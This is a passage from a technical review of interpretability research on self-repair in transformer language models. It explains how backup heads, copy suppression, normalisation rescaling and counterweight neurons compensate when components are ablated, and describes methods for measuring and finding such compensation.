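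Some of the recovery also came from the negative name-movers. After the knockout they lowered the right answer's score less, and L10H7 even began to raise it. So the earliest evidence that other heads take over a removed head's job was mixed with evidence that some heads suppress the right answer less.

Gong and colleagues repeated the knockout in 2026 and found most of the same backups with a new search method. Their knockout reduced the logit difference by 11%, about twice the original 5% but still small. The intact model's score also differs between the two studies, so they did not measure exactly the same thing.

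### Whole layers on factual questions

Wang and colleagues suspected that the effect came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and could train it to work without them. They did not know whether the effect existed beyond the one task and model they studied.

McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for compensation, although it might still contribute in GPT-2. Their prompts were 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner professionally plays. They tracked the logit of the token to which the model gave the highest probability.

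They assessed each layer's importance in two ways. First they calculated the layer's direct effect in the intact model. Then they ablated the layer by replacing its output at the last position with its outputs on 15 other prompts, and measured the total change in the logit. As already described, the total effects were mostly smaller than the direct ones. The two measures were also only weakly correlated, except in the late layers.

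To locate the difference, they ablated one layer and recalculated the direct effect of every layer after it. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. This compensation by a later layer is called the Hydra effect. Several late MLP layers also lowered the answer's logit by less than they had before the ablation.

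For each removed layer and prompt, they then added up the downstream changes and compared the total with the layer's direct effect. For the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of what the removal took away. For every layer past 13, the restoration was incomplete on average.

The 70% figure combines attention layers contributing more to the answer with MLP layers opposing it less, in proportions that depend on depth. For removals at layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from the MLPs. The figure therefore does not mean that other attention layers took over 70% of the work.

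The paper also reports that, for layer 23, a straight line fitted to compensation against direct effect explains 92% of the variation in compensation across prompts. This figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the direct effect was repaired.

### A formula for one head

Rushing and Nanda turned this comparison into a measure that works for single heads. It follows from the fact that a logit is a sum of direct effects. Write Δ for the value after the ablation minus the value before, and calculate every direct effect (DE) with the normalisation factor from the intact run. Components before the ablated head, or in parallel with it, do not change. The change in the logit of the correct token is then

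Δlogit = ΔDE of the ablated head + ΔDE of all later heads + ΔDE of all later MLPs + the effect of the changed normalisation factor

If nothing later responded, only the first term on the right would remain. Self-repair is everything else:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE of the ablated head

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Rushing and Nanda replace its output with the output it gave on unrelated text, which usually has almost no direct effect on this token, so ΔDE is about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Later parts of the model have made up for 60% of the loss. For the same head, other outcomes would give these results:

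| Change in logit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | No net compensation |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| 0 | 0.5 | Full repair |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Overshoot: the prediction improves |
| −0.8 | −0.3 | Breakage: later components also do worse |

The signs flip for a head that lowers the correct token's logit. If its direct effect is −0.5, removing it should raise the logit by 0.5. If the logit rises by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and here the negative number means the model has compensated. A table of self-repair values is therefore hard to interpret without the direct effects.

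The formula gives a net amount. Suppose removing the head directly lowers the logit by 0.5. One later head loses input it needed and contributes 0.4 less, while another acts as a backup and contributes 0.3 more. The logit falls by 0.6 in total, so self-repair comes out at −0.1 even though there was a real backup, because the loss from the first later head was larger than the backup's contribution.

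### Single heads on ordinary text

Wang and colleagues had used one kind of sentence, and McGrath and colleagues had removed entire layers. Rushing and Nanda tested whether compensation also happens when a single head is removed on ordinary text. They ablated every attention head in Pythia-1B, one at a time, on a million tokens of the Pile, the model's training dataset. They also tested other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B, some of them on less text.

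Most heads do very little on most tokens, so an average over all the text would be mostly noise. For their comparison across models, Rushing and Nanda therefore kept only the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect, which is 20,000 out of a million. The results describe each head on those tokens and may not hold for the rest of the text.

In every model family tested, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair. The repair was usually partial, so ablating a head still caused a small but noticeable drop. Some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also seemed to be repaired. No attention or MLP layer comes after them, so only the final normalisation can explain those cases.

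Repair varied widely from token to token, which the averages did not show. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads, L22H11 and L20H6, were partly repaired on average, but on single tokens the repair ranged from almost nothing to more than the whole direct effect. For L20H14, the size of the direct effect had no clear relation to the damage from removing the head. They took this as a sign that the model may repair some heads almost completely. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanistic explanation.

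Some of this noise may come from the ablation. McGrath and colleagues found that replacement outputs from different prompts had very different effects, and they recommend averaging over many. If Rushing and Nanda used only one replacement for each token, as their description suggests, part of the scatter reflects which text the replacement came from.

Noisy repair is also hard to express as a percentage. In an invented example with two tokens, the head's direct effect on the first is 1.0 and the repair is 0.3, or 30%. On the second, the direct effect is 0.01 and the repair is 0.2, or 2,000%. The average of the two percentages is 1,015%. If percentages above 100 count as 100, as in one of Rushing and Nanda's summaries, the average is 65%. Dividing the total repair by the total direct effect gives about 50%. All three calculations are correct, so a claim that a model repairs some percentage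 of a head means little without the averaging method.

They were not very worried that self-repair would hinder the search for circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the others, so a head can lose much of its measured effect to self-repair and still stand out. The risk of missing a head is greater for borderline heads and for narrow tasks on which repair is nearly complete. The name-copying task is one of these, and tests on repeated random tokens are just as narrow.

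### A challenge to the idea that repair is noisy

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the conclusion that self-repair has no single explanation. They argue that later components respond in a regular way to the signal from an earlier one, whether or not it has been ablated, and that many already oppose that signal in the intact model. They attribute much of the irregularity in self-repair to standard ablations, which change the signal by a different amount on every prompt and so make the response vary too.

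To test this, they asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the effect on the answer. They then weakened or reversed these neurons' signals in controlled steps and measured how much selected later components contributed to the answer at each step. Of 81 such components, 68 responded reliably. Straight lines fitted to three of the steps predicted the contributions at two intermediate steps reasonably well, with an *R*² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model (1 would be a perfect prediction).

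That is good evidence that compensation can be orderly when the experimenter controls how much signal is lost. It is weaker evidence about ordinary text, because Ahmad and colleagues selected later components that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, and measured a single answer token. They also tested the name-copying task in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern. Neither experiment covers the mixture of text on which Rushing and Nanda saw the noise, so the two findings are compatible. Each response could be regular while the sum of many responses to an uncontrolled ablation looks erratic.

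### Repair in small and large models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, extend Rushing and Nanda's measure of self-repair from single heads to groups and ask whether repair depends on model size. They subtract the actual fall in the logit difference from the removed heads' direct contribution to it. They divide the result exactly into weaker opposition, changes in all other components, and normalisation.

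Their prompts are again sentences with two names, and most of the removed heads help retrieve the right name, so these results are not directly about induction heads. They used six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they removed enough of the top heads to take away about 0.8 of direct contribution, choosing the heads on one set of prompts and measuring the results on 2,000 new ones. The last column below is the repair divided by the contribution removed.

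| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Repair | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.864 | 108% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | −0.226 | 1.021 | 128% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | −0.027 | 0.783 | 104% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 0.412 | 46% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.829 | 0.561 | 0.268 | 32% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 0.270 | 32% |

The three smaller models did slightly better after losing the heads, so an ordinary knockout would have suggested that the heads were useless or even harmful. The larger models repaired less than half of the loss. Most of this drop in repair occurred between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters.

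This matters because much of the best-documented evidence for backup heads comes from GPT-2 small, which is much smaller than the larger Pythia models. But size is unlikely to be the only factor. McGrath and colleagues found about 70% restoration in a model with 7 billion parameters, more than twice the share in Pythia-6.9B. They removed whole layers, used factual questions and left normalisation out of their calculation, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they do show that we shouldn't expect a fixed rate of repair for models of a given size.

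Gupta and colleagues also show that a net figure can greatly understate how much some heads contribute to the repair. In Pythia-12B, the direct effects of the remaining attention heads rose by only 0.07 in total after the removal. But freezing the 34 heads that had responded most helpfully at their outputs from the intact run lowered the logit difference by a further 0.30. Other heads may have changed in the opposite direction and cancelled out most of this help, but Gupta and colleagues have not tested this.

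When the researchers also froze the heads that normally oppose the answer, the logit difference fell by 1.018, more than the 0.851 that the removed heads had contributed directly. The removed heads must therefore have affected the logit difference indirectly too, probably by supplying information to later components.

### Heads that work through other heads

The same problem is much worse for heads that hardly write to the logits. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. For such layers, the difference between the two is a poor measure of repair, because there was little direct effect to restore. Ahmad and colleagues make the related criticism that reading a component's output as a contribution to the logits becomes less reliable the further the component is from the end of the model. They argue that this is why earlier studies found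 compensating components only in late layers.

The induction heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit illustrate the difficulty. In the sentence about Mary and John, L5H5 and L6H9 are active at the second *John*, where they attend to *went*, the word after the first *John*. Ordinarily this would help the model predict *went*. Here, other heads in layers 7 and 8 use their output to identify *John* as a repeated name and locate its first appearance. These heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it stops the name-movers from attending to *John*.

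The induction heads write at one position and the model predicts *Mary* at another, so their direct effect on that prediction is zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing one of them would lower the *Mary* logit by 1.6 if nothing else responded, but a later head supplies the same information and recovers 0.6, so the logit falls by only 1.0. Since ΔDE is zero, the formula misses the 0.6 of real repair and gives a self-repair of −1.0, which looks like breakage.

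The formula works better on repeated random tokens, because an induction head then writes the next token at the position where the model predicts it. It still measures only that part of what the head does. The 2% filter narrows the measurement further, since it selects the tokens on which a head writes most directly to the answer and can leave out those on which it mainly passes information to other heads.

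The formula is almost useless for previous-token heads, because they have no direct effect on the copied token. Any loss from removing one will look like breakage, however much of it the model repaired. This weakens Rushing and Nanda's anecdotal remark that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be repaired. They do not explain how they judged this, and if they relied on direct effects, they could not have detected the repair of a previous-token head. They describe the focus on direct effects as a strong limitation of their study.

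To measure repair without relying on direct effects, researchers have to prevent it and observe how performance changes. Gong and colleagues first ablate a primary set of heads and record the model's performance. They then repeat the ablation while freezing one other head, so that it cannot respond. The further drop in performance is the repair that this head was providing, whether it wrote to the logits directly or acted through later components.

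The two approaches can give quite different estimates of repair. After the three name-movers were removed, the direct effect of the eight backups rose by 1.11. When Gong and colleagues froze all eight together, the logit difference fell by only 0.57 more. Other components probably made up for part of the backups' contribution too, in which case the rise in direct effect overstates how much the model depended on them.

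Gong and colleagues also applied the freezing test to induction heads, on repeated tokens, to check their method of finding backups. They compared the method's ranking of heads with the repair each head provided. Across four kinds of head, including induction heads, the rank correlation averaged only 0.12. This suggests that the ranking contains some information about repair, but it does not show how much of a removed induction head's work other heads restore.

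## What produces the compensation

The compensation could come from rescaling by the final normalisation, from weaker opposition by other components, or from heads that are inactive until another head stops working. The last is much harder to demonstrate than the other two. None of the studies of these mechanisms tested induction heads separately, so their implications for induction heads are mostly predictions.

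### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions. At the second *river*, an induction head writes (1, 0) to it and the rest of the model writes (3, 3). The first dimension points towards *coat*. The model divides the stream by its length, and the logit of *coat* is ten times the first number in the result.

The intact stream is (4, 3), which has length 5, so the logit is 10 × 4/5 = 8. The head's direct effect is 10 × 1/5 = 2. Without the head, the stream is (3, 3), which has length 4.24, so the logit is 10 × 3/4.24 = 7.07. Removing the head lowers the logit by 0.93 instead of 2, even though the outputs of the rest of the model are unchanged.

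Rushing and Nanda derive the general formula for a head in the last layer, where no other component can respond. If *S* is the normalisation factor before the ablation and *S*′ the factor after it, then

Δlogit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S*′) × ΔDE of the head

In the example, *S*/*S*′ is 1.18, so the first term adds 1.43 and the second subtracts 2.36. The first term is proportional to the whole logit of *coat*, not just the head's share, so a small change in scale can offset much of one head's contribution if the model was already confident. Models are usually confident on repeated random tokens, and parallel induction heads push the residual stream in similar directions. Rescaling should therefore be substantial in the tests that researchers use for induction.

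Apart from a fixed offset, the final normalisation multiplies every logit by the same positive number, which changes the gaps between tokens but not their order. If a knockout has put *seven* above the correct answer, *coat*, this rescaling will not reverse them. It can make a drop in logit difference look smaller, but it does not explain why a model still gives the right answer.

In Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda measured the factor while ablating L11H2, a head in the last layer, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The factor shrank on 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. For one head in GPT-2 small, however, all three methods rescaled the stream by similar amounts.

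Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect. For each token, they took the part of the self-repair that later heads and MLPs did not account for, divided it by the head's direct effect, and capped the result between 0% and 100%. They then averaged over the selected tokens. The caps hide tokens on which rescaling made the loss worse or overcompensated for it. Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement.

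Elsewhere, the paper describes normalisation's contribution as 30% of the self-repair, which is different from 30% of a head's direct effect. If a model makes up for 60% of a head's direct effect and normalisation accounts for 30 of those 60 percentage points, normalisation is responsible for half of the self-repair.

### Neurons that stop erasing

Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component that adds *x* and a later one that subtracts 0.7*x*. They call this cancelling "erasure" and its disappearance after an ablation "anti-erasure". For anti-erasure to occur, the later component must be responding to the earlier one, because a neuron that lowers the logit of *coat* for an unrelated reason will keep lowering it after the ablation.

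McGrath and colleagues had found erasure in whole MLP layers. To see which neurons were responsible, Rushing and Nanda ablated L10H11 in Pythia-160M and selected the tokens on which the final MLP layer repaired the most. On each of these tokens, the neuron that contributed most to the repair usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole nearly always raised that logit, so an analysis of whole layers would have missed the erasure.

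A few neurons can have a large effect. In Llama-7B, one of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer made up for at least 10% of head L30H8's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens tested. The tokens tested were again the 2% on which the head mattered most.

The share of all self-repair that comes from such neurons is harder to estimate. Choosing the neuron that changed most on each token guarantees that some neuron will look important, and many others change by small amounts in both directions. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the layer change enough to matter in total, though their changes largely cancel out. The changes in the top few neurons can therefore add up to more than the layer's net repair. The researchers decided against publishing a summary percentage because small changes to the experiment could have altered it a lot.

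The neurons involved also vary from one text to another. When the researchers listed the ten neurons that compensated most for the ablation of L10H11 on each token, no neuron appeared on the list for more than 16% of tokens, so a small, permanent set of backup neurons is unlikely. A better explanation is that different neurons suppress different predictions, and which neurons suppress less after the ablation depends on what the ablated head was predicting.

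### Copy suppression

Attention heads can erase too. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explain what head L10H7 does in GPT-2 small. If earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that token's score. They argue that this corrects a tendency to copy too readily and makes the model's probabilities more accurate. Their account explains 76.9% of the head's impact.

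L10H7 is one of the two negative name-movers in the name-copying task. The name-movers in layer 9 write *Mary* into the stream. L10H7 finds *Mary* earlier in the sentence and lowers its score, which is called copy suppression. Removing the name-movers weakens the prediction of *Mary*, so L10H7 suppresses it less. McDougall and colleagues report that copy suppression explains 39% of the self-repair in one narrow task. Rushing and Nanda identify name-copying as the task where it partly explains the backup behaviour.

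Repeated random sequences meet both conditions for copy suppression. Every correct token in the second copy has already appeared in the first, and the earlier components that predict it include the induction heads. L5H5 and L6H9, the induction heads in the name-copying circuit, come well before layer 10. L10H7 should therefore suppress *coat* in the intact model and suppress it less after a successful knockout of the induction heads. Those heads would then look less important than they are, even if no other head had taken over any induction.

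The size of this effect would depend on how many heads the researcher removes. L10H7 responds to the prediction in the stream, whichever heads put it there. If several parallel induction heads predict *coat* strongly, removing one may hardly change the suppression. A simple test would measure L10H7's direct effect on *coat* before and after removing the induction heads, first one at a time and then together.

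### Measuring the response at several strengths

Anti-erasure and copy suppression both suggest that compensation comes from opposition already present in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this is true of self-repair in general. An ordinary ablation cannot show whether they are right, because it compares only two states, intact and ablated. Suppose a later component contributes −0.8 before an ablation and −0.4 after it. Its contribution could have risen steadily as the earlier signal weakened, or stayed at −0.8 until the signal fell below some threshold and then jumped to −0.4.

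To separate these possibilities, Ahmad and colleagues gradually varied the signal in their true/false experiment. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. They then measured how far the logits for the right verdict exceeded those for the wrong one, averaging over several spellings of "true" and "false". One or two neurons, which they call the core, carried about half of this margin.

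Suppose that a core neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. The midpoint is 4. The dose λ, pronounced "lambda", gives the activation's position relative to these values. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its normal activation, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 gives it the activation from the other statement. In general, if *m* is the midpoint and Δ is the partner's activation minus the original one,

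activation at dose λ = *m* − λΔ/2

For the true statement, Δ is 2 − 6 = −4, so the activation is 4 + 2λ. A dose of +½ gives 5, which halves the part of the signal that separates true from false.

The next step is to measure how much a later neuron contributes at each dose. Ahmad and colleagues use one intervention inside another:

1. They set the core to the chosen dose on both statements. The two activations are then equally far from the midpoint, on opposite sides.
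2. They run the false statement and record the later neuron's activation.
3. They run the true statement with the core still at that dose, give the later neuron the activation they have just recorded, and let everything after it respond.
4. The fall in the margin is the later neuron's contribution. They then repeat the steps with the statements reversed.

A neuron with a positive contribution supports the right verdict, and one with a negative contribution opposes it. Both runs in the comparison have the same altered core, so the damage from altering it cancels out. The measurement also includes effects that pass through other components, whereas earlier studies were limited to direct effects.

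### The affine law

If the later neuron responds in proportion to the core's signal, its contribution *E* follows a straight line:

*E*(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is the contribution at dose 0, when the core carries no information about whether the statement is true. The slope γ is how much the contribution changes per unit of dose. The law is called affine because it describes a straight line with a constant term.

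In Mistral-7B, one neuron in layer 31 has an own value of −0.40 on true statements and a slope of −0.40. On the fitted line, its contribution is −0.80 in the intact model, −0.40 with the core at dose 0, and about zero with the core's signal fully reversed. The neuron opposes the verdict less as the core weakens, and this change would look like compensation in an ordinary ablation.

Ahmad and colleagues call units with a negative slope "counterweights" and units with a positive slope "relays". A relay passes on the core's signal, so its contribution falls when the core's does. Of the 68 units that responded reliably, most of them single neurons, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays.

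They fitted the lines at doses +1, 0 and −1 and tested them at +½ and −½. The median error was 9% of the unit's total range, which is strong evidence against an abrupt switch in most of these units.

The new measurements are weaker evidence that the relationship is exactly linear. The new doses lay between the old ones, so any smooth curve through the same points could have predicted the new values well. By the paper's measure of error, joining neighbouring measurements with line segments predicted them about four times better than the fitted lines, and a quadratic curve about six times better. The curvature was small, and including it in the fit barely changed the slopes. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses levelled off, so the law does not describe more extreme interventions.

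### Does anything switch on?

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that ablation releases opposition already present in the intact model, and that no component needs to detect a fault or start a repair. This fits the Mistral neuron in layer 31 very well. But they define a counterweight by its slope alone, and a unit can have a negative slope without opposing the right answer in the intact model.

Another Mistral neuron, number 4907 in layer 24, has an own value of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093. Its fitted contribution is almost zero in the intact model, 0.095 at dose 0, and 0.19 at full reversal. It does almost nothing while the core works normally and supports the right verdict once the core weakens, as one would expect of a backup. One component of an attention head in layer 22 already contributes about 0.22 in the intact model and rises to 0.30 at dose 0. Ahmad and colleagues recognise such hybrids,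 in which the slope and the intact contribution have opposite signs.

Their experiment on name-copying in GPT-2 small raises the same problem. They used 300 pairs of prompts with the two names exchanged, and varied the signal from two of the three name-movers, L9H6 and L9H9. Of the ten heads that could respond, seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. One of the seven is L10H0, the third name-mover. It raises the correct name's score in the intact model, so calling it a counterweight means only that it contributes more when the other two contribute less.

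The experiment does confirm that copy suppression is important. L10H7 had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next head's. L11H10, the only head with a clearly curved response, appeared to respond largely to L10H7, because its curve became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues controlled L10H7 along with the core. They also found that the heads with the steepest slopes were those whose query weights best matched what the name-movers write. That fits copy suppression, because the query determines where a head attends.

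Two of the heads that Wang and colleagues named as backups, L10H1 and L10H6, hardly responded. Both already behaved much like name-movers in the intact model, so they may just keep working in parallel. The count of seven depends on the method, since all ten heads qualified with the reference values that Ahmad and colleagues used for the true/false task.

The results therefore support gradual responses more than the idea that every response is a release of opposition, and they are consistent with the graded growth of backup heads. Ahmad and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out a component that is almost unconnected to the core's signal in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation.

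### Where ordinary ablations fall

Any value that a researcher puts into the core corresponds to some dose. To find it, one rearranges the earlier formula: for a replacement value *v*, λ = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ. For the neuron with activations of 6 and 2, the usual methods give these doses:

| Replacement | Value put in | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 6 or 2 | +1 | +1 |
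| Midpoint | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Partner's activation | 2 or 6 | −1 | −1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Mean ablation, if the average is 4.5 | 4.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Resample ablation from a similar true statement | 6 | +1 | −1 |
| Resample ablation from a similar false statement | 2 | −1 | +1 |

Zero ablation removes the signal only if the midpoint between the neuron's normal values for true and false statements is zero. Here the midpoint is not zero, so zero ablation pushes the neuron past its normal value for false statements on the true statement, and doubles the signal for "false" on the false statement.

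Mean ablation is close to neutral on average if the reference data contain equal numbers of true and false statements. The dose on a single pair can still be extreme, because the formula divides by the difference between the two activations. If they are 4.2 and 3.8, replacing the activation on the true statement with an average of 4.5 gives a dose of 2.5. The largest dose Ahmad and colleagues found under mean ablation was 5.1 in absolute value. Mean ablation of the two name-movers was also neutral on average, but the dose fell outside −1 to +1 on 8% of pairs for L9H9 and 40% for L9H6.

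When resample ablation draws its replacements from the same task, it has a roughly even chance of barely changing the signal or reversing it, depending on whether the replacement comes from a statement of the same kind or the opposite kind. If the law holds, each replacement also shifts every counterweight and relay by a predictable amount, which could account for some of the noise in self-repair.

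### Why 30% and 4.5% can both be right

Ahmad and colleagues also checked whether normalisation could explain the measured changes. They tested one strongly responding neuron in each of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on 50 pairs of statements per model. In half of the comparisons, rescaling would have moved the neuron's contribution in the wrong direction. In the other half, it explained at most 4.5% of the change. That maximum came at a dose of −7, while the maximum at −1 was 0.6%.

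This seems to contradict the figure of 30% from Rushing and Nanda, but the percentages have different denominators:

| Source | Figure | Share of what | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | About 30% due to normalisation | The removed head's direct effect | Replacing one head's output on ordinary text |
| Ahmad and colleagues | At most 4.5% due to normalisation | The change in one later neuron's contribution | Reversing the core's signal on true/false questions |
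| McDougall and colleagues | 39% due to copy suppression | The self-repair | Ablation in a narrow task |

An invented example shows how the first two figures can hold in the same model. The logit of *coat* is 10, an induction head contributes 1, and removing the head causes normalisation to scale up every remaining contribution by 3%. The remaining 9 becomes 9.27, which offsets 27% of the head's direct effect. A later neuron contributes −0.50 before the removal and −0.20 after it. Normalisation explains none of that change, because rescaling alone would have moved the neuron's contribution slightly further from zero, to −0.515.

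Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, whereas reversing a core neuron replaces its signal with a different one, which is larger at high doses, so the stream can grow. Ahmad and colleagues note that their check does not carry over to experiments that delete a component. Anyone removing an induction head should therefore still hold the normalisation factor at its intact value, or at least measure how much it changes.

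### How far the law reaches

The main evidence for the law comes from a single answer token in one task, and from units that Ahmad and colleagues chose by their vocabulary. The choice did not depend on how the units responded, which is a strength, but it favours units that write directly about the verdict and leaves out those that pass on information in a less readable form. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the model.

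They examined whether the slopes reflect the model's structure or just the way they measured them. In each model, later units whose input weights more closely matched the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. However, the match predicted the size of a unit's contribution in the intact model about equally well, so it is hard to know whether the weights reveal anything specific to compensation.

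None of the core components was an induction head, but the method could be adapted. *Lamp river coat seven lamp river* and *lamp river seven coat lamp river* contain the same words, but the correct next word is *coat* for the first and *seven* for the second. A researcher could gradually change an induction head's output from its value on the first sequence to its value on the second, and measure how later heads affect the logit difference between *coat* and *seven*. If the later heads' contribution is negative when the induction head is intact and changes linearly with its output, that would indicate released opposition. If their contribution starts near zero and rises as the induction head weakens, that would point to a backup.

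This is more complicated with ordinary random sequences, because any of thousands of tokens could come next. Ahmad and colleagues show, though only in theory, that with more than two possible answers, the same replacement is a different dose for each later component.

### Why training might produce it

McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout, the first explanation proposed, cannot be the whole explanation. It might still increase the amount of repair, but none of these studies tested this by training the same model with and without dropout.

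Even if dropout encourages redundancy, it would not necessarily produce backups that take over only when another head fails. Several heads that always do the same job in parallel would protect the model just as well.

Copy suppression suggests that the compensation is a side effect of learning to predict ordinary text and has nothing to do with damage. A model that copies too readily makes serious mistakes on such text, so training can favour a head that moderates copying. When a researcher removes the components this head was moderating, it suppresses copying less, which compensates for their removal.

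Ahmad and colleagues found evidence that ordinary pretraining is enough to produce the compensation. The main counterweights in their instruction-tuned models responded in the same way in the base versions. In three models, the counterweights restored a larger share of the margin destroyed by the intervention in the base version than in the tuned one. In Qwen, for example, they restored 22% to 27% before tuning and 9% to 10% after. The absolute effects were often larger after tuning, but so was the margin.

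Rushing and Nanda propose a broader explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds an estimate of the final prediction, and each layer tends to reduce the remaining error. Later heads that could write *Mary* therefore add little when an early head has already written it, but if the early head is removed, the error remains and a later head corrects it.

In preliminary experiments, the backup name-movers began to move names when given the version of the stream that the original name-movers normally read. Some heads also respond to their own output. In GPT-2 medium, adding a scaled-up copy of L21H1's output to its input reduced the head's direct effect, and a larger copy reduced it further. This suggests that some heads do less when their contribution is already in the stream. It is also the kind of graded response that the affine law describes.

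Rushing and Nanda have the impression that previous-token and induction heads are not repaired, and they see this as evidence against the hypothesis that any later layer can correct a draft answer. They suggest that these heads may do work so basic that the rest of the model depends on it for every prompt. The hypothesis also fits poorly with circuits that need several heads in a fixed order. It may describe the final copying of an answer better than the steps that locate it.

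Models may also learn to cope with damage they never saw in training. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small models without MLPs on undamaged number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and then replaced some of the numbers. Their ten-layer model still predicted the next number correctly half the time with about 40% of the numbers corrupted. They also made some or all of the eight heads in a single layer attend equally to every earlier position. Accuracy stayed close to its previous level when averaged over the choice of layer.

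Robustness to corrupted inputs can emerge without training on corrupted inputs, but Garg and Beck trained both of their small models with a dropout rate of 0.1, so their results do not show that it can emerge without dropout. Further training on sequences with half the numbers corrupted raised the tolerated corruption from 40% to 90%, with almost no loss of accuracy on uncorrupted sequences. Exposure to damage during training can therefore make a model much more robust, which makes the dropout hypothesis more plausible but does not confirm it.

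Garg and Beck treat recovery from corrupted inputs as related to self-repair but distinct from it. An arithmetic sequence repeats the same information, so a model can answer correctly from the undamaged numbers, much as parallel heads continue to work after one of them is removed. In 2, 4, 0, 8, 10, the other numbers still show that the step is two, and the experiment always leaves the last number intact. A repeated random sequence lacks this redundancy. If someone replaces the first *coat* in *lamp river coat seven lamp river*, nothing else in the text shows what should follow the second *river*.

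## Finding backup heads and removing them together

When a model keeps copying after researchers remove its top induction heads, the next step is to find the heads responsible. Backups are the hardest to find because they may do nothing useful until the other heads are gone. Gong and colleagues designed conditional co-ablation to find them. They tested it mainly on the name-copying heads of GPT-2 small, where earlier work had identified eight backups, and more briefly on induction heads in eight other models.

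### Why the intact model can hide a backup

Gong and colleagues show the problem with a small formula for the logits:

logits = base + [*q* + (1 − *q*) × *b*] × *w*

Here *w* is a push towards the right answer, such as *coat*, and *q* is 1 while the primary set is in place and 0 once it is removed. The backup's activation *b* is 1 normally and 0 after an ablation. An irrelevant head has the same activations but does not appear in the formula.

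| Heads removed | Push towards *coat* |
|---|---|
| None | *w* |
| Backup | *w* |
| Irrelevant head | *w* |
| Primary set | *w* |
| Primary set and irrelevant head | *w* |
| Primary set and backup | 0 |

When *q* is 1, (1 − *q*) is zero, so removing the backup changes nothing. Gradients don't detect the backup either, because the derivative of the logits with respect to *b*, (1 − *q*)*w*, is also zero. The results for the two heads differ only in the last two rows, both of which require removing the primary set.

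The proof covers only scores that use a candidate's own activation, derivative and ablation effect. A score that relates the candidate to the primary heads can do better without any ablation. In the formula, for example, lowering *q* slightly makes the derivative for *b* non-zero. Perfect dormancy is also an extreme case. The eight known backups in GPT-2 small already contribute a little to the right answer in the intact model, so ordinary scores have a small effect to detect.

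### Comparing two states of the model

Conditional co-ablation measures each candidate's effect twice:

1. Run the intact model on a set of prompts and record the logits.
2. Ablate each candidate on its own and record how the logits change.
3. Ablate the whole primary set together and record the new logits.
4. Keep the primary set ablated, ablate each candidate as well, and record the further change.
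5. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4, and rank the candidates by the result.

To measure the size of a change *v*, Gong and colleagues weight each token by the probability *p* that the intact model gives it:

size(*v*) = sum over tokens of *p* × (*v* − weighted average of *v*)²

Subtracting the average removes any shift that all logits share. They then average the size over prompts.

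In an invented example, the model gives *coat* a probability of 0.9 and *seven* 0.1. Ablating head A lowers the logit of *coat* by 1 in the intact model and by 3 after the primary set is removed. The sizes of these effects are 0.09 and 0.81, so A's growth is 0.72. Ablating head B lowers the logit by 4 in both states, so its size is 1.44 both times and its growth is zero. If we measured only after removing the primary set, we would rank B first, although its role has not changed.

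The subtraction also helps separate backups from counterweights. A counterweight has a large effect in the intact model and a smaller one when there is less to oppose, so its growth is negative. However, squaring discards the sign of the effect, so a head that starts to harm the prediction after the ablation can rank as high as one that starts to help.

A candidate backup head could interact with each primary head separately or with any combination of them. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a candidate's effect on the logits equals the sum of all these interactions, so the method does not need to test every combination. However, interactions with opposite signs can cancel in the sum.

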